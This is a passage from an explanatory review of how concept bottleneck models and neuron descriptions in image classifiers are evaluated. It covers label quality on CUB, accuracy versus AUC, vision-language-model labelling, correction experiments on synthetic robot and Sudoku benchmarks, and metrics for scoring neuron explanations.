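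Saralajew and colleagues also scored each trained model against the labels it had not learned from. The CEM that scored 94.9% on class-level labels scored 81.2% on image-level labels, which describe the individual photograph. This is about the same as the 82% that a program would score if it always recognised the species and output that species' class-level labels, ignoring everything else in the photograph.

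Training on image-level labels does not fix this. A CEM trained that way scored 79.8% on image-level labels, slightly less than the CEM trained without them, and 84.1% on class-level labels. The researchers conclude that the two sets of labels capture the same underlying attributes, and they treat the 84.1% as evidence in favour of image-level training. They may be right, since a network can average out individual workers' mistakes. But a network that partly recognises species would also produce this pattern, and concept accuracy can't show which explanation is correct.

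### What an accuracy of 80% is worth

Absent concepts inflate accuracy on CUB, as they did in the brambling example. Suppose 20 of the 112 concepts are visible in a photograph, and a model marks 18 concepts as present, 12 of them correctly. Its accuracy is (12 + 86) / 112 = 87.5%, but its precision is 12 / 18 = 67% and its recall is 12 / 20 = 60%. A detector that marks every concept as absent would have an accuracy of 82%.

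The real numbers for CUB look much like this example. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, give the share of positive concept labels in CUB as 20%, or about 22 of 112. If this is the share for class-level labels, it can be combined with the disagreement figures above to estimate how a model with a perfect score on class-level labels would do against the workers' judgements:

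| Per photograph, out of 112 concepts | Worker marked it present | Worker marked it absent |
|---|---|---|
| On the species list | about 15 | about 7 |
| Not on the species list | about 13 | about 77 |

Its precision would be about 68% and its recall about 54%. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and some of the seven apparent errors per photograph will be workers' mistakes. Still, a model can have a published concept accuracy of 100% even though the person looking at the photograph did not see about a third of the concepts it names.

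The same table shows that workers marked about 28 of 112 concepts as present in each photograph, so a detector that always outputs "absent" would score about 75% on image-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues measured about 80% for a CBM and a CEM trained and tested on these labels. At that accuracy, a model misjudges around 22 concepts per photograph, nearly as many as the 28 marked present.

Because accuracy depends heavily on the share of absent concepts, researchers often also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of present cases a detector finds against the share of absent cases it wrongly marks as present, at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, however rare the concept is.

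| Labels for training and testing | Model | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CEM | 94.9% | 0.90 |
| Class-level | CBM | 94.8% | 0.89 |
| Image-level | CEM | 79.8% | 0.67 |
| Image-level | CBM | 80.2% | 0.64 |
| Image-level | CBM limited to small patches | 74.8% | 0.70 |

On image-level labels, the CBM has an accuracy of 80%, but its AUC of 0.64 is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. The last row, also from Saralajew and colleagues, shows a model restricted so that each concept score depends on one small patch of the image. It has the lowest accuracy of the three models with image-level labels but the highest AUC, so choosing by accuracy would mean picking a model that ranks the photographs less well.

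Labeling errors account for part of the gap between 0.64 and 1. Even a perfect detector would lose points whenever a worker made a mistake, and with only one worker per photograph, the number of mistakes is unknown. So the image-level scores probably understate what the models can detect, while the class-level scores overstate it, both by amounts that are hard to determine.

### How good the labels from vision-language models are

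Debole and colleagues tested labels from VLMs in the study of concept bottlenecks that they released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. They used CUB and two other datasets:

- Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes with one object in a coloured room. Its 42 concepts are colours, sizes and shapes, and the class is whether the object is a red pill.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The classifier has to predict gender from 39 other attributes, such as eyeglasses or a goatee.

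Every labelling system received the list of concepts that had human labels, so that each answer could be compared with a human label. The three systems were CLIP, the detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small multimodal model that answered yes or no for each concept. Each cell of the table gives precision and then recall.

| Labels from | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
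| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO's labels look nearly as good as human ones on birds but are mostly wrong on coloured blocks. Debole and colleagues suggest that label quality depends on whether the VLM's training data included similar concepts and whether the images resemble those it was trained on. Training data drawn from much of the internet surely includes red walls and blue floors, so they suspect that the errors come from the artificial look of the Shapes3d scenes.

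The high scores on birds may simply be due to the use of class-level labels as the reference. Debole and colleagues do not state which CUB labels they used, but they almost certainly used the class-level ones, because the 112-concept version of CUB comes with them. In addition, a CBM that they trained on human labels reaches a concept AUC of 0.97 in their follow-up, and the CBM of Saralajew and colleagues got 0.89 on class-level labels but only 0.64 on image-level ones.

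If the reference labels are class-level, a labelling system that is given the species name has a large advantage, and LLaVA-Phi3 was given it. The prompt that Debole and colleagues print in the 2025 version states the class of the image before asking about the concept. A language model with some knowledge of birds can answer such a question without using the picture. For CelebA, the class is only the person's gender, which reveals far less about the concepts.

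Grounding DINO may have had a similar advantage. Debole and colleagues may have kept VLG-CBM's rule of searching an image only for the concepts listed under its class, and taken each species' list from the class-level labels. The detector could then hardly mark a wrong concept, which would explain its precision of 0.97. They don't describe this step, so this is only a suspicion. The CelebA labels describe individual photographs, so the results for that dataset are a safer guide to how well these systems detect features.

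CLIP outputs a similarity score instead of a yes or no, so the researchers used human labels from a small part of the test set to fit a cutoff for each concept. This help would not be available to someone who uses CLIP because they have no human labels.

The figures are also macro averages, so they are hard to convert into a share of true statements. A macro average for a yes/no concept is usually the mean of two values, one for "present" and one for "absent", so guessing gives a recall of about 0.5. If the table uses this definition, CLIP's 0.58 on birds is close to guessing. But some values for Shapes3d are far below 0.5, so the researchers seem to have counted differently there, perhaps because its colours exclude one another. The table is safer to use for comparing systems within a dataset than for concluding from a value of 0.69 that 69% of the marked concepts are present.

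All three models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Debole and colleagues left out larger models because labelling every image for every concept would have taken too much computing time. Their results apply to CBMs built with these three models, and the best current multimodal models may well label concepts better.

### Good classes from poor concepts

Next, Debole and colleagues trained classifiers on the VLM labels. They compared LaBo, the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM with an ordinary CBM trained on human labels. For the classes, they report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

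F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example with 18 marked concepts, F1 would be 2 × 0.67 × 0.60 / 1.27 = 0.63. For the concepts, they also report a value they call the area under the ROC curve. Many of these values are below 0.5, and the value for LaBo on CUB is 0.25. If these values really are areas under the ROC curve, then given one bird with a feature and one without it, LaBo usually gives the higher score to the bird without it, and reversing its scores would produce a decent detector.

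The older figures are probably areas under a different curve instead, the one that plots precision against recall. *Concepts Worth Having* tests the same types of model on the same datasets, with nearly identical class F1 scores, but gives LaBo a concept AUC of 0.66 on CUB.

The two areas can differ considerably. Suppose ten images are ranked by their score for a concept, and the only two that contain it are in third and fourth place. Each ranks above six of the eight images without the concept, so the area under the ROC curve is 12/16 = 0.75. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average of the precision at each image that contains the concept. Precision is 1/3 at third place and 2/4 at fourth, so the average is 0.42.

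Random scores give an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of images with the concept. In the follow-up, this share averages 14% for Shapes3d, 22% for CelebA and 20% for CUB, and all of the older precision-recall areas are above these levels. The table gives both versions.

| Dataset | Model | Class F1 (older study) | Concept area (older study) | Concept ROC AUC (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
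| Shapes3d | CBM, human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| CelebA | CBM, human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| CUB | CBM, human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
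| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The corrected reading makes the concepts look less bad, but it still supports Debole and colleagues' main finding that a model can classify well with poor concepts. On CelebA, all three models with VLM labels predict gender slightly better than the CBM with human labels, although their concept scores are far worse. The most extreme case is the label-free CBM on CUB, which classifies birds about as well as the CBM with human labels but has a concept AUC of 0.45. Its scores for a concept such as "yellow belly" sort the photographs no better than chance, yet an explanation from this model would cite them as reasons.

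The label-free CBM can do this because it starts from a network already trained to recognise these species, and 112 numbers computed from such a network can separate the species whatever concept names the numbers are given.

Predicting concepts well also doesn't guarantee accurate classification. VLG-CBM predicts concepts with an AUC of 0.91 on CUB but has a lower class F1 than the label-free CBM. Among the models that Debole and colleagues trained, those that predicted concepts better also classified better on Shapes3d but worse on CelebA. Classification accuracy alone is therefore very weak evidence that a concept model's explanations are correct.

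The experiment is a little unfair to the three VLM-based models. In the original systems, a language model writes the concept list, with 370 concepts for the label-free CBM on birds, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo. Debole and colleagues replaced these lists with the 112 attributes of CUB, which include phrases like "all-purpose beak", "eyebrow head" and "buff nape". CLIP was probably trained on few captions that mention an all-purpose beak. It may do better with the more natural phrases in the original lists, but there are no human labels for those.

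### A few hundred human labels

*Concepts Worth Having* proposes a compromise called VH-CBM (vision-plus-human-guided CBM). It uses a VLM's image embeddings but not its predictions of whether a phrase fits an image. People label a few hundred images, and the system extends those labels to similar images.

It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value for a new point from known points nearby. The following formula determines how much one image counts as evidence about another:

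K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖z_a − z_b‖² / (2ρ²))

Here z_a and z_b are the embeddings of the two images, and training sets α and ρ separately for each value of a concept. With α = 1, K is 1 for two images with the same embedding, 0.61 at a distance of ρ, and 0.01 at a distance of 3ρ. If a new photograph is close to several that people labelled "striped chest", the system gives that concept a high probability. If no labelled photograph is near, it marks the prediction as uncertain. The calculation does not use the words "striped chest", so the concept's meaning comes from the people who applied the label, not from how CLIP encodes the phrase.

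Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340. From the second batch on, the system selected the concepts it was least certain about for labelling, with the same total number of judgements. Random selection worked about as well. They tested the method with embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv3, an image model trained without text. The table gives the ROC AUC of the concepts.

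| Dataset | Share of training images labelled | Best of the three VLM models | CBM trained on the same human labels | VH-CBM (CLIP / DINOv3) | CBM with all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.97 |

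The fourth column shows an ordinary CBM that learned its concepts from 340 images with human labels. It predicts concepts better than all three VLM models on every dataset except CUB, so most of the improvement comes from the human labels, and the Gaussian process adds less. With DINOv3 embeddings on CelebA and Derma, a plain linear classifier trained on the same labels did as well as VH-CBM or slightly better.

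The same caution applies to the CUB result. If the labels are class-level, labelling one photograph labels the whole species, and 340 random photographs would include about 164 of the 200 species. A system that groups birds by species could then copy the labels for most species to their other photographs. DINOv3 embeddings are good at grouping birds. With them, VH-CBM reaches a class F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the CBM with all human labels. CelebA has no such shortcut, and VH-CBM's gain there over the CBM with the same labels is small, at least in AUC.

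VH-CBM's concept probabilities are also better calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, concepts given a probability of 70% are present in about 70% of cases. Debole and colleagues sorted the predictions by probability and kept a running total of the differences between the true labels (1 or 0) and the predicted probabilities. If the model is well calibrated, the differences cancel and the total stays near zero. VH-CBM's error on this measure was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the CBM with all human labels, even though that model ranks the images well. With reliable probabilities, an explanation tool could leave out every concept below, say, 80%, and users could estimate how many of the remaining concepts are false.

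### Medical images

General VLMs can fail badly outside everyday photography, as the results on Derma, the skin-lesion dataset in the table above, show. VLG-CBM's concept AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing, and the other two VLM models get 0.56 and 0.57. All three have a concept F1 of 0.42. This F1 is the average of the F1 for "present" and the F1 for "absent", so a detector that always outputs "absent" would score higher, about 0.47, on a concept as rare as the average one here.

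The dataset is an odd test of explanations because its seven concepts are types of lesion, not signs a doctor could look for in the image, such as streaks or dots. The class is whether the lesion is malignant or benign, so a sentence built from these concepts would give one diagnosis as the reason for another. The results show that CLIP and Grounding DINO are poor at diagnosing skin lesions, which is harder than finding a visible sign.

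Datasets with visible signs exist, but they have problems of their own. Skirzyński and colleagues went through the common ones and noted the faults in their concept labels:

- SkinCon has 3,230 images of skin conditions with 48 concepts such as "plaque". The labels contain errors, and some concepts are a matter of opinion.
- Derm7pt has 2,022 images of possible melanomas with seven patterns that dermatologists look for. Here too, some of the concepts are subjective.
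- CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays with 14 findings. Its labels contain errors and subjective judgements, and many values are missing because a finding was "not mentioned".

The missing values in CheXpert make precision hard to measure. A radiologist looking for pneumonia may not mention an old rib fracture. If the auditor treats "not mentioned" as "absent", a model that correctly reports the fracture gets a false positive. Leaving out all the missing values limits the score to findings that a radiologist thought worth writing down, which are likely to be the more obvious or more serious ones. The "not visible" judgements in CUB raise a similar problem, but a second person can check those against the photograph.

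### What agreement with labels leaves open

Some labels are opinions, such as "attractive", "big nose" and "young" in CelebA. A model that matches these labels has learned the opinions of the people who labelled the pictures, so a user who disagrees with the explanation "because the person is attractive" has not found an error in the usual sense.

Many of the concepts that explanations cite have no labels. The lists that language models wrote for birds include "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is a property of diamonds, and "named after anna mary robertson, better known as grandma moses". Debole and colleagues also found "a loud caw" in the list for VLG-CBM, despite that method's filter against non-visual entries. No photograph can show a caw, so the phrase is false or meaningless as a statement about the image. A test with a fixed list of labelled attributes leaves out such phrases, so the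 scores in this section don't cover some of the worst entries that users of the original systems can see.

The averages also combine correctly and incorrectly classified images. Suppose a model's concept precision is 85% on the 80% of images that it classifies correctly, and 40% on the rest. If it marks the same number of concepts in every image, its overall precision is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%. For someone who reads explanations to catch misclassifications, the relevant precision is 40%. The program that looks up concepts by species is an extreme case. Measured against class-level labels, it makes concept errors only in photographs that it misclassifies. In those photographs, its concepts match the wrongly predicted species perfectly, which makes the mistake more convincing.

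Even when a concept prediction matches a correct label, the match doesn't show which part of the image produced the score. Saralajew and colleagues traced the scores of their patch-limited model and found that, with class-level training, it often used the bird's head to predict concepts about the wings and tail. For example, it correctly predicted "striped wing" while making little use of the wing.

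Finally, comparing predicted concepts with human labels does not test whether those concepts influenced the classification. The seeds under the brambling count as a true positive because they are in the image, although they had no effect on the classification. To detect such errors, a researcher has to know what the classifier used. One way is to build images and classifiers for which this is fixed in advance.

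## Tests in which the right answer is known

Some researchers generate their own images because the concept labels of real photographs contain mistakes and no formula turns a bird's visible features into its species. They choose the concepts, write the rule that determines the class from the concepts, and draw each image from a list of concepts, so they know what it contains. They can then change one thing at a time, such as who labels the concepts, and trace any difference in the results to that change.

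A network can learn shortcuts even from artificial images, so it may not reach its answers by the known rule that determines the right ones. Researchers therefore also change the concept scores and record what happens to the predictions. If a model's predictions depend on the stated concepts, correcting wrong scores should make the model more accurate.

### Glorps and Drents

Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind from cartoon robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. Nine body parts vary: head, body, knees, elbows, antennae, ears, mouth, hands and feet. Each has two values, such as a round or a square head, but the feet come in ten variants (five pointy and five flat) and the hands in six. That makes 2⁷ × 10 × 6 = 7,680 different robots. Their colours also vary but are unrelated to the type.

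The type depends on a score, in which each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not:

score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

The probability that the robot is a Glorp is 1 / (1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other features has a score of 18 − 16.5 = 1.5, so the probability that it is a Glorp is above 99%. If it also has knees, its score is −1.5 and it is almost certainly a Drent. Hands have no effect on the label. For 8% of robots, the score is so close to zero that chance decides some of the labels, and a model given every feature would be right 99% of the time.

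The researchers made the task harder than the rule suggests. The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and at that size the trained concept detectors cannot recognise knees and judge them correctly only about half the time. Elbows affect the type but are missing from the concept lists the researchers drew up from the rule. The training images contain six of the ten foot variants, while the test images contain all ten in equal numbers.

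Skirzyński and colleagues then trained CBMs on five lists of concepts. The "true" list has seven concepts from the rule and describes feet as either pointy or flat. The "observed" list has the concepts that people would write down after looking at the training robots, so it replaces pointy and flat with the six types of feet found on those robots. The other three lists rely on automation, and the team used the label-free CBM for them. One keeps the observed concepts but takes the labels from CLIP, one comes from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one consists of single words that CLIP ranked.

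The table gives the share of test robots that each CBM classified correctly, before and after the researchers replaced its concept scores with the right values. They did this only for robots where a correction had a reasonable chance of changing the answer.

| Concept list | No corrections | Up to one concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Observed concepts | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
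| Observed concepts, labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Concepts from a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% |

An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% accuracy. The CBM with the true concepts scores below that before its concepts are corrected and above it afterwards, and a single correction per robot provides nearly all of the gain. Corrections lower the accuracy of the CBM with labels from CLIP. Once every concept on its list has the right value, it reaches 53.6%, which is hardly better than guessing because the two types of robot are equally common.

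### Giving a model its own answers

A correction changes wrong values to right ones, but it also replaces a graded score with a yes or no. To separate the two effects, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the experiment without corrections. They rounded each of the model's own predictions to yes or no, with the cutoff at 0.5, and fed those answers back in, so no concept changed from present to absent or the reverse. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose scores they replaced, averaged over replacing up to one concept, up to three, and all of them.

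| Concept list | Model's own yes/no answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Observed concepts | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Observed concepts, labels from CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Concepts from a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With the automated lists, the models lost about as much accuracy when their scores were rounded to yes or no as when the scores were replaced with the right answers, so most of the loss comes from discarding the exact scores. Suppose a model gives "round head" a score of 0.6 for one robot and 0.9 for another. Both count as yes, and an explanation would include "round head" for both. If higher scores happen to go with Glorps for some other reason, the model can use the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 to tell the types apart. Rounding removes that difference. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these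 models rely on leakage, meaning the scores contain information about the class beyond whether the named concepts are present.

Some of the loss may have more benign causes. In the label-free CBM, a "yes" sets the score to the 95th percentile of its training values and a "no" sets it to the 5th, so a weak yes becomes a very strong one. Few such combinations of extreme scores may have occurred in the last layer's training data. Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about whether a concept is present. Even so, a reader who gets a list of present and absent concepts from such a model does not have enough information to work out its answer.

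The results were different for the CEM, which represents each concept by a vector. With the true concepts, its own answers lowered its accuracy on the affected robots by 16.4 points, while the right answers raised it by 18.0 points. With labels from CLIP, its overall accuracy was 84.8% both before and after all corrections. Only about 5% of the robots qualified for a correction, so a user who corrected this model's concepts would almost never change its prediction of a robot's type.

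### Two helpers who are right 80% of the time

Outside a benchmark, corrections come from people or other models, and both make mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a simulated expert, which was 80% accurate on every concept, with corrections from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that accepts images. Gemini was given larger pictures of the robots, 224 pixels wide, and was about 80% accurate overall.

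The expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have given, and Gemini's gave it 11%. Both figures combine the true and the observed concepts. With the true concepts alone, Gemini's corrections slightly lowered accuracy, from 84.5% to 83.6%.

The reason is that Gemini doesn't help with knees. The CBM's knee detector is right on about 50 of 100 robots, and the expert raises that to 80. Gemini is also right about knees on only 50% of robots, so its answers add nothing. To average 80% over seven concepts, it must average (7 × 80 − 50) / 6 = 85% on the other six. It is therefore better than the expert on most of the concepts, but those are the ones where the CBM needs less help.

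The researchers confirmed this by swapping only the two sources' answers about knees. The table gives the CBM's accuracy with the true concepts.

| Source of the corrections | Up to one concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Gemini | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Gemini, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% | 85.7% |
| Expert, with Gemini's answers on knees | 84.0% | 84.0% |

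The results swap almost exactly, whereas exchanging the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The expert, who is wrong 20% of the time, helps more by correcting one concept than by correcting all of them, because correcting them all also replaces some right scores with wrong ones.

An average concept accuracy, such as those reported for CUB, can hide the same problem. Two sets of concept labels can have the same average accuracy, yet one can be much less useful if its errors are on the feature that decides close cases.

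### When the list lacks a concept

With the observed concepts, the CBM remained less accurate than the ordinary network even after perfect corrections. Four of the ten foot variants never appeared in training, and they account for 40% of the test robots. For a robot with pointy three-sided feet, one of the missing variants, the right value for each of the six foot concepts is "no". The corrected list is therefore accurate but doesn't indicate that the feet are pointy, which is the feature with the most weight in the rule. The CBM was right on 77% of robots with missing variants and on 92% of the rest. With the true concepts, which include "pointy feet", the figures were 91% and 93%.

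Checking the listed concepts against the image would not reveal this gap.

Some newer designs pass information from the image to the class prediction in addition to the listed concepts, and could in principle make up for a missing one. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three of them, and none beat the ordinary network on the observed concepts, even with perfect corrections. Because they knew which concept was missing, they could find out why:

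- The CEM's vectors contained the missing information. A probe trained on robots with the new feet could tell pointy from flat with an accuracy of at least 99%. But a probe trained on the familiar feet was right on only 30% to 90% of the new ones, depending on the training run, so the information was there in a form that the rest of the model had not learned to use.
- ProbCBM describes each concept by a probability distribution and replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For concepts that its detector could not recognise, the two vectors were nearly identical, so a correction changed almost nothing.
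- ECBM trains concept detection and classification together. It was about 8 points more accurate when the researchers switched off the concept part of the training, which suggests that learning an incomplete list had made its internal features worse.

ProbCBM did especially badly when one type was rare. Under a second rule, 87.5% of robots are Glorps, and ProbCBM classified every robot as a Glorp. Correcting up to three of its concepts hardly changed that, while an ordinary CBM went from 83.9% to 96.6% with the same kind of correction.

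A developer can also damage a model by removing a reason that looks wrong. Knees count against being a Glorp, but both types can have them, so a developer might think a negative weight on knees is a mistake and forbid it. When the researchers did this, the weight became zero, and accuracy before corrections rose because the knee detector was no better than chance. Correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model. The negative weight was correct, and a developer who compared only accuracy before corrections would have chosen the worse model.

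### How errors add up over a list

The same team built a second benchmark from pictures of completed Sudoku boards. A CBM has to use 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, to decide whether a board is valid. One concept, for example, is "row 5 contains every digit once". The board is valid only if all 27 hold.

At the higher image resolution, 97.5% of the concept predictions were correct, but 25% of the boards had at least one wrong prediction, so an explanation listing all 27 concepts would contain a false statement for one board in four. At the lower resolution, accuracy fell to 92.3% and the share of boards with an error rose to 59%. If errors were independent, these shares would be 1 − 0.975²⁷ = 50% and 1 − 0.923²⁷ = 89%. The actual shares are lower because errors cluster, as one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once.

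### From robots to skin and birds

Cartoon robots are much simpler than photographs, and Skirzyński and colleagues warn that the accuracies they report may be higher than a real task would allow. They expect a finding to carry over to a real task if the mechanism behind the finding is also present there. They checked whether this holds for the harm done by correcting automatically labelled concepts, using two collections of real images: Derm7pt, with its seven concepts from dermatology, and the first 25 species of CUB, with the image-level labels for all 312 attributes.

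| Dataset | Concept labels | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt | Label-free CBM | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| CUB, 25 species | Human workers | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, 25 species | Label-free CBM | 84.8% | 44.5% |

On both datasets, corrections helped the CBM with human labels but not the label-free CBM. How much they harmed the label-free CBM is less certain. On Derm7pt, it fell to 60.0% when the researchers corrected up to two concepts, but had almost recovered once they corrected all seven. The large fall on CUB comes from a single training run, and the "right" values there include the workers' mistakes. Before any correction, the label-free CBM classified the birds more than twice as accurately as the CBM with human labels, but it lost this advantage when its concept scores had to match what people had marked in the photographs.

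### Testing the description of a neuron

Explanations built from neurons, like those of Wojciechowski and colleagues, depend on a short phrase for each neuron, such as "gushes of water". Nobody designed the neuron, so there is no rule to compare the phrase with. But if the phrase is correct, pictures of gushing water should activate the neuron, and researchers can test whether they do. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) automated this test in *CoSy*. An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, creates pictures from the phrase. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the test compares how strongly the neuron responds to each set.

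CoSy reports two numbers. The first is an AUC for how well the neuron's activation separates generated pictures from control photographs, where 0.5 means that the phrase is no better than chance. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

MAD = (mean activation on generated pictures − mean activation on controls) / standard deviation on controls

Kopf and colleagues checked the test itself on neurons in the last layer of classifiers. Each of these neurons gives the score for one class, so the class name is the right description. Across four networks, the average AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 for the right names and 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen names. The neurons responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges of responses overlapped heavily.

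The team then tested descriptions of neurons deeper inside six networks. MILAN, the program that supplied the phrases for Wojciechowski and colleagues, had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65, close to chance. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT reached 0.73 to 0.96, but it may have an advantage because it uses AUC to choose the class label that best separates a neuron's strong responses from its weak ones. MILAN probably has a disadvantage, since it produces phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. A low score can therefore mean that the phrase is wrong or that it is too vague to illustrate, though a phrase that vague is also of little use to someone reading an explanation.

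### Testing the score

A neuron that responds to all pets would get an excellent CoSy score for the description "dog", because every generated dog would activate it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses such a neuron to compare ways of scoring descriptions. The neuron responds to two photographs of dogs and one of a cat, but not to three others, which show a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Here recall is the share of activating photographs that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting photographs that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of photographs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

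| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The right description, "pet", has the same recall as "animal" and the same precision as "dog" or "cat", and only IoU singles it out. In many user studies, people see the images that most activate a neuron and judge whether a description fits them. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, such studies measure only recall, so a description that is far too general can get a perfect score.

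The researchers turned the example into two tests, which both start from the correct concept labels for a neuron and corrupt them. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds incorrect positive labels until the number of positive labels doubles, which imitates a description that is too general. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed a test if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. The table gives results for some of the 18 metrics, averaged over real neurons from vision and language models.

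| Metric | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are extra |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% |
| MAD | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |

The first five metrics passed and the other thirteen did not, although two of those gave mixed results. Rare concepts cause most of the failures. Suppose a neuron responds to exactly the 20 finches among 10,000 photographs, and someone deletes ten of the finch labels. The neuron now seems to respond to ten photographs without a finch. Its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, but its AUC falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because those ten apparent mistakes are a tiny share of the 9,990 unlabelled photographs.

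This also affects the concept scores of CBMs, because researchers usually evaluate them with the same measure, ROC AUC. In the finch example, half of the photographs with a high score have no finch label, yet the AUC is nearly perfect. An explanation tool can therefore have a high AUC for a rare concept and still be wrong half the time when it names that concept.

CoSy's metrics tolerate missing labels, which is useful because its control photographs are not labeled for the phrase and some will contain the concept by chance. A stricter metric would lower a good description's score because of those photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated pictures, which are good for measuring precision, with real photographs for measuring recall.

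A metric can pass both checks and still be flawed. Cosine similarity, for example, changes if a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations, even though this doesn't change what the neuron detects. The researchers also used neurons with known concepts to measure how well each metric ranked right descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, while CoSy's AUC and MAD scored 0.76 and 0.70.

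### The same descriptions on real photographs

Descriptions of neurons look much worse when they are scored by correlation. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers which ImageNet photographs fit a description and compared the answers with the neuron's activations. They tested five description methods on 100 neurons in each of two networks. The average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Even at 0.19, a description would account for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

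Mistakes by the workers explain part of this. In a trial, they were wrong on about 13% of images. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class, so at that rate a worker who checked all of them for one class would correctly mark about 44 as belonging to it and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. To limit the problem, the researchers showed only 90 photographs per neuron, chosen mostly from those likely to matter, and weighted the answers to correct for this selection. They also used a statistical estimate of the workers' reliability to combine the ratings of two workers. Some noise will have remained, but the methods ranked in much the same order when SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, labelled the photographs instead.

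The two methods that use language models to write descriptions did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think these methods produce descriptions that are too specific because they focus on the images with the strongest activations. One of them used GPT-4o, an older model, but a stronger model would still write narrow descriptions if it saw only those images. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which a single phrase cannot capture.

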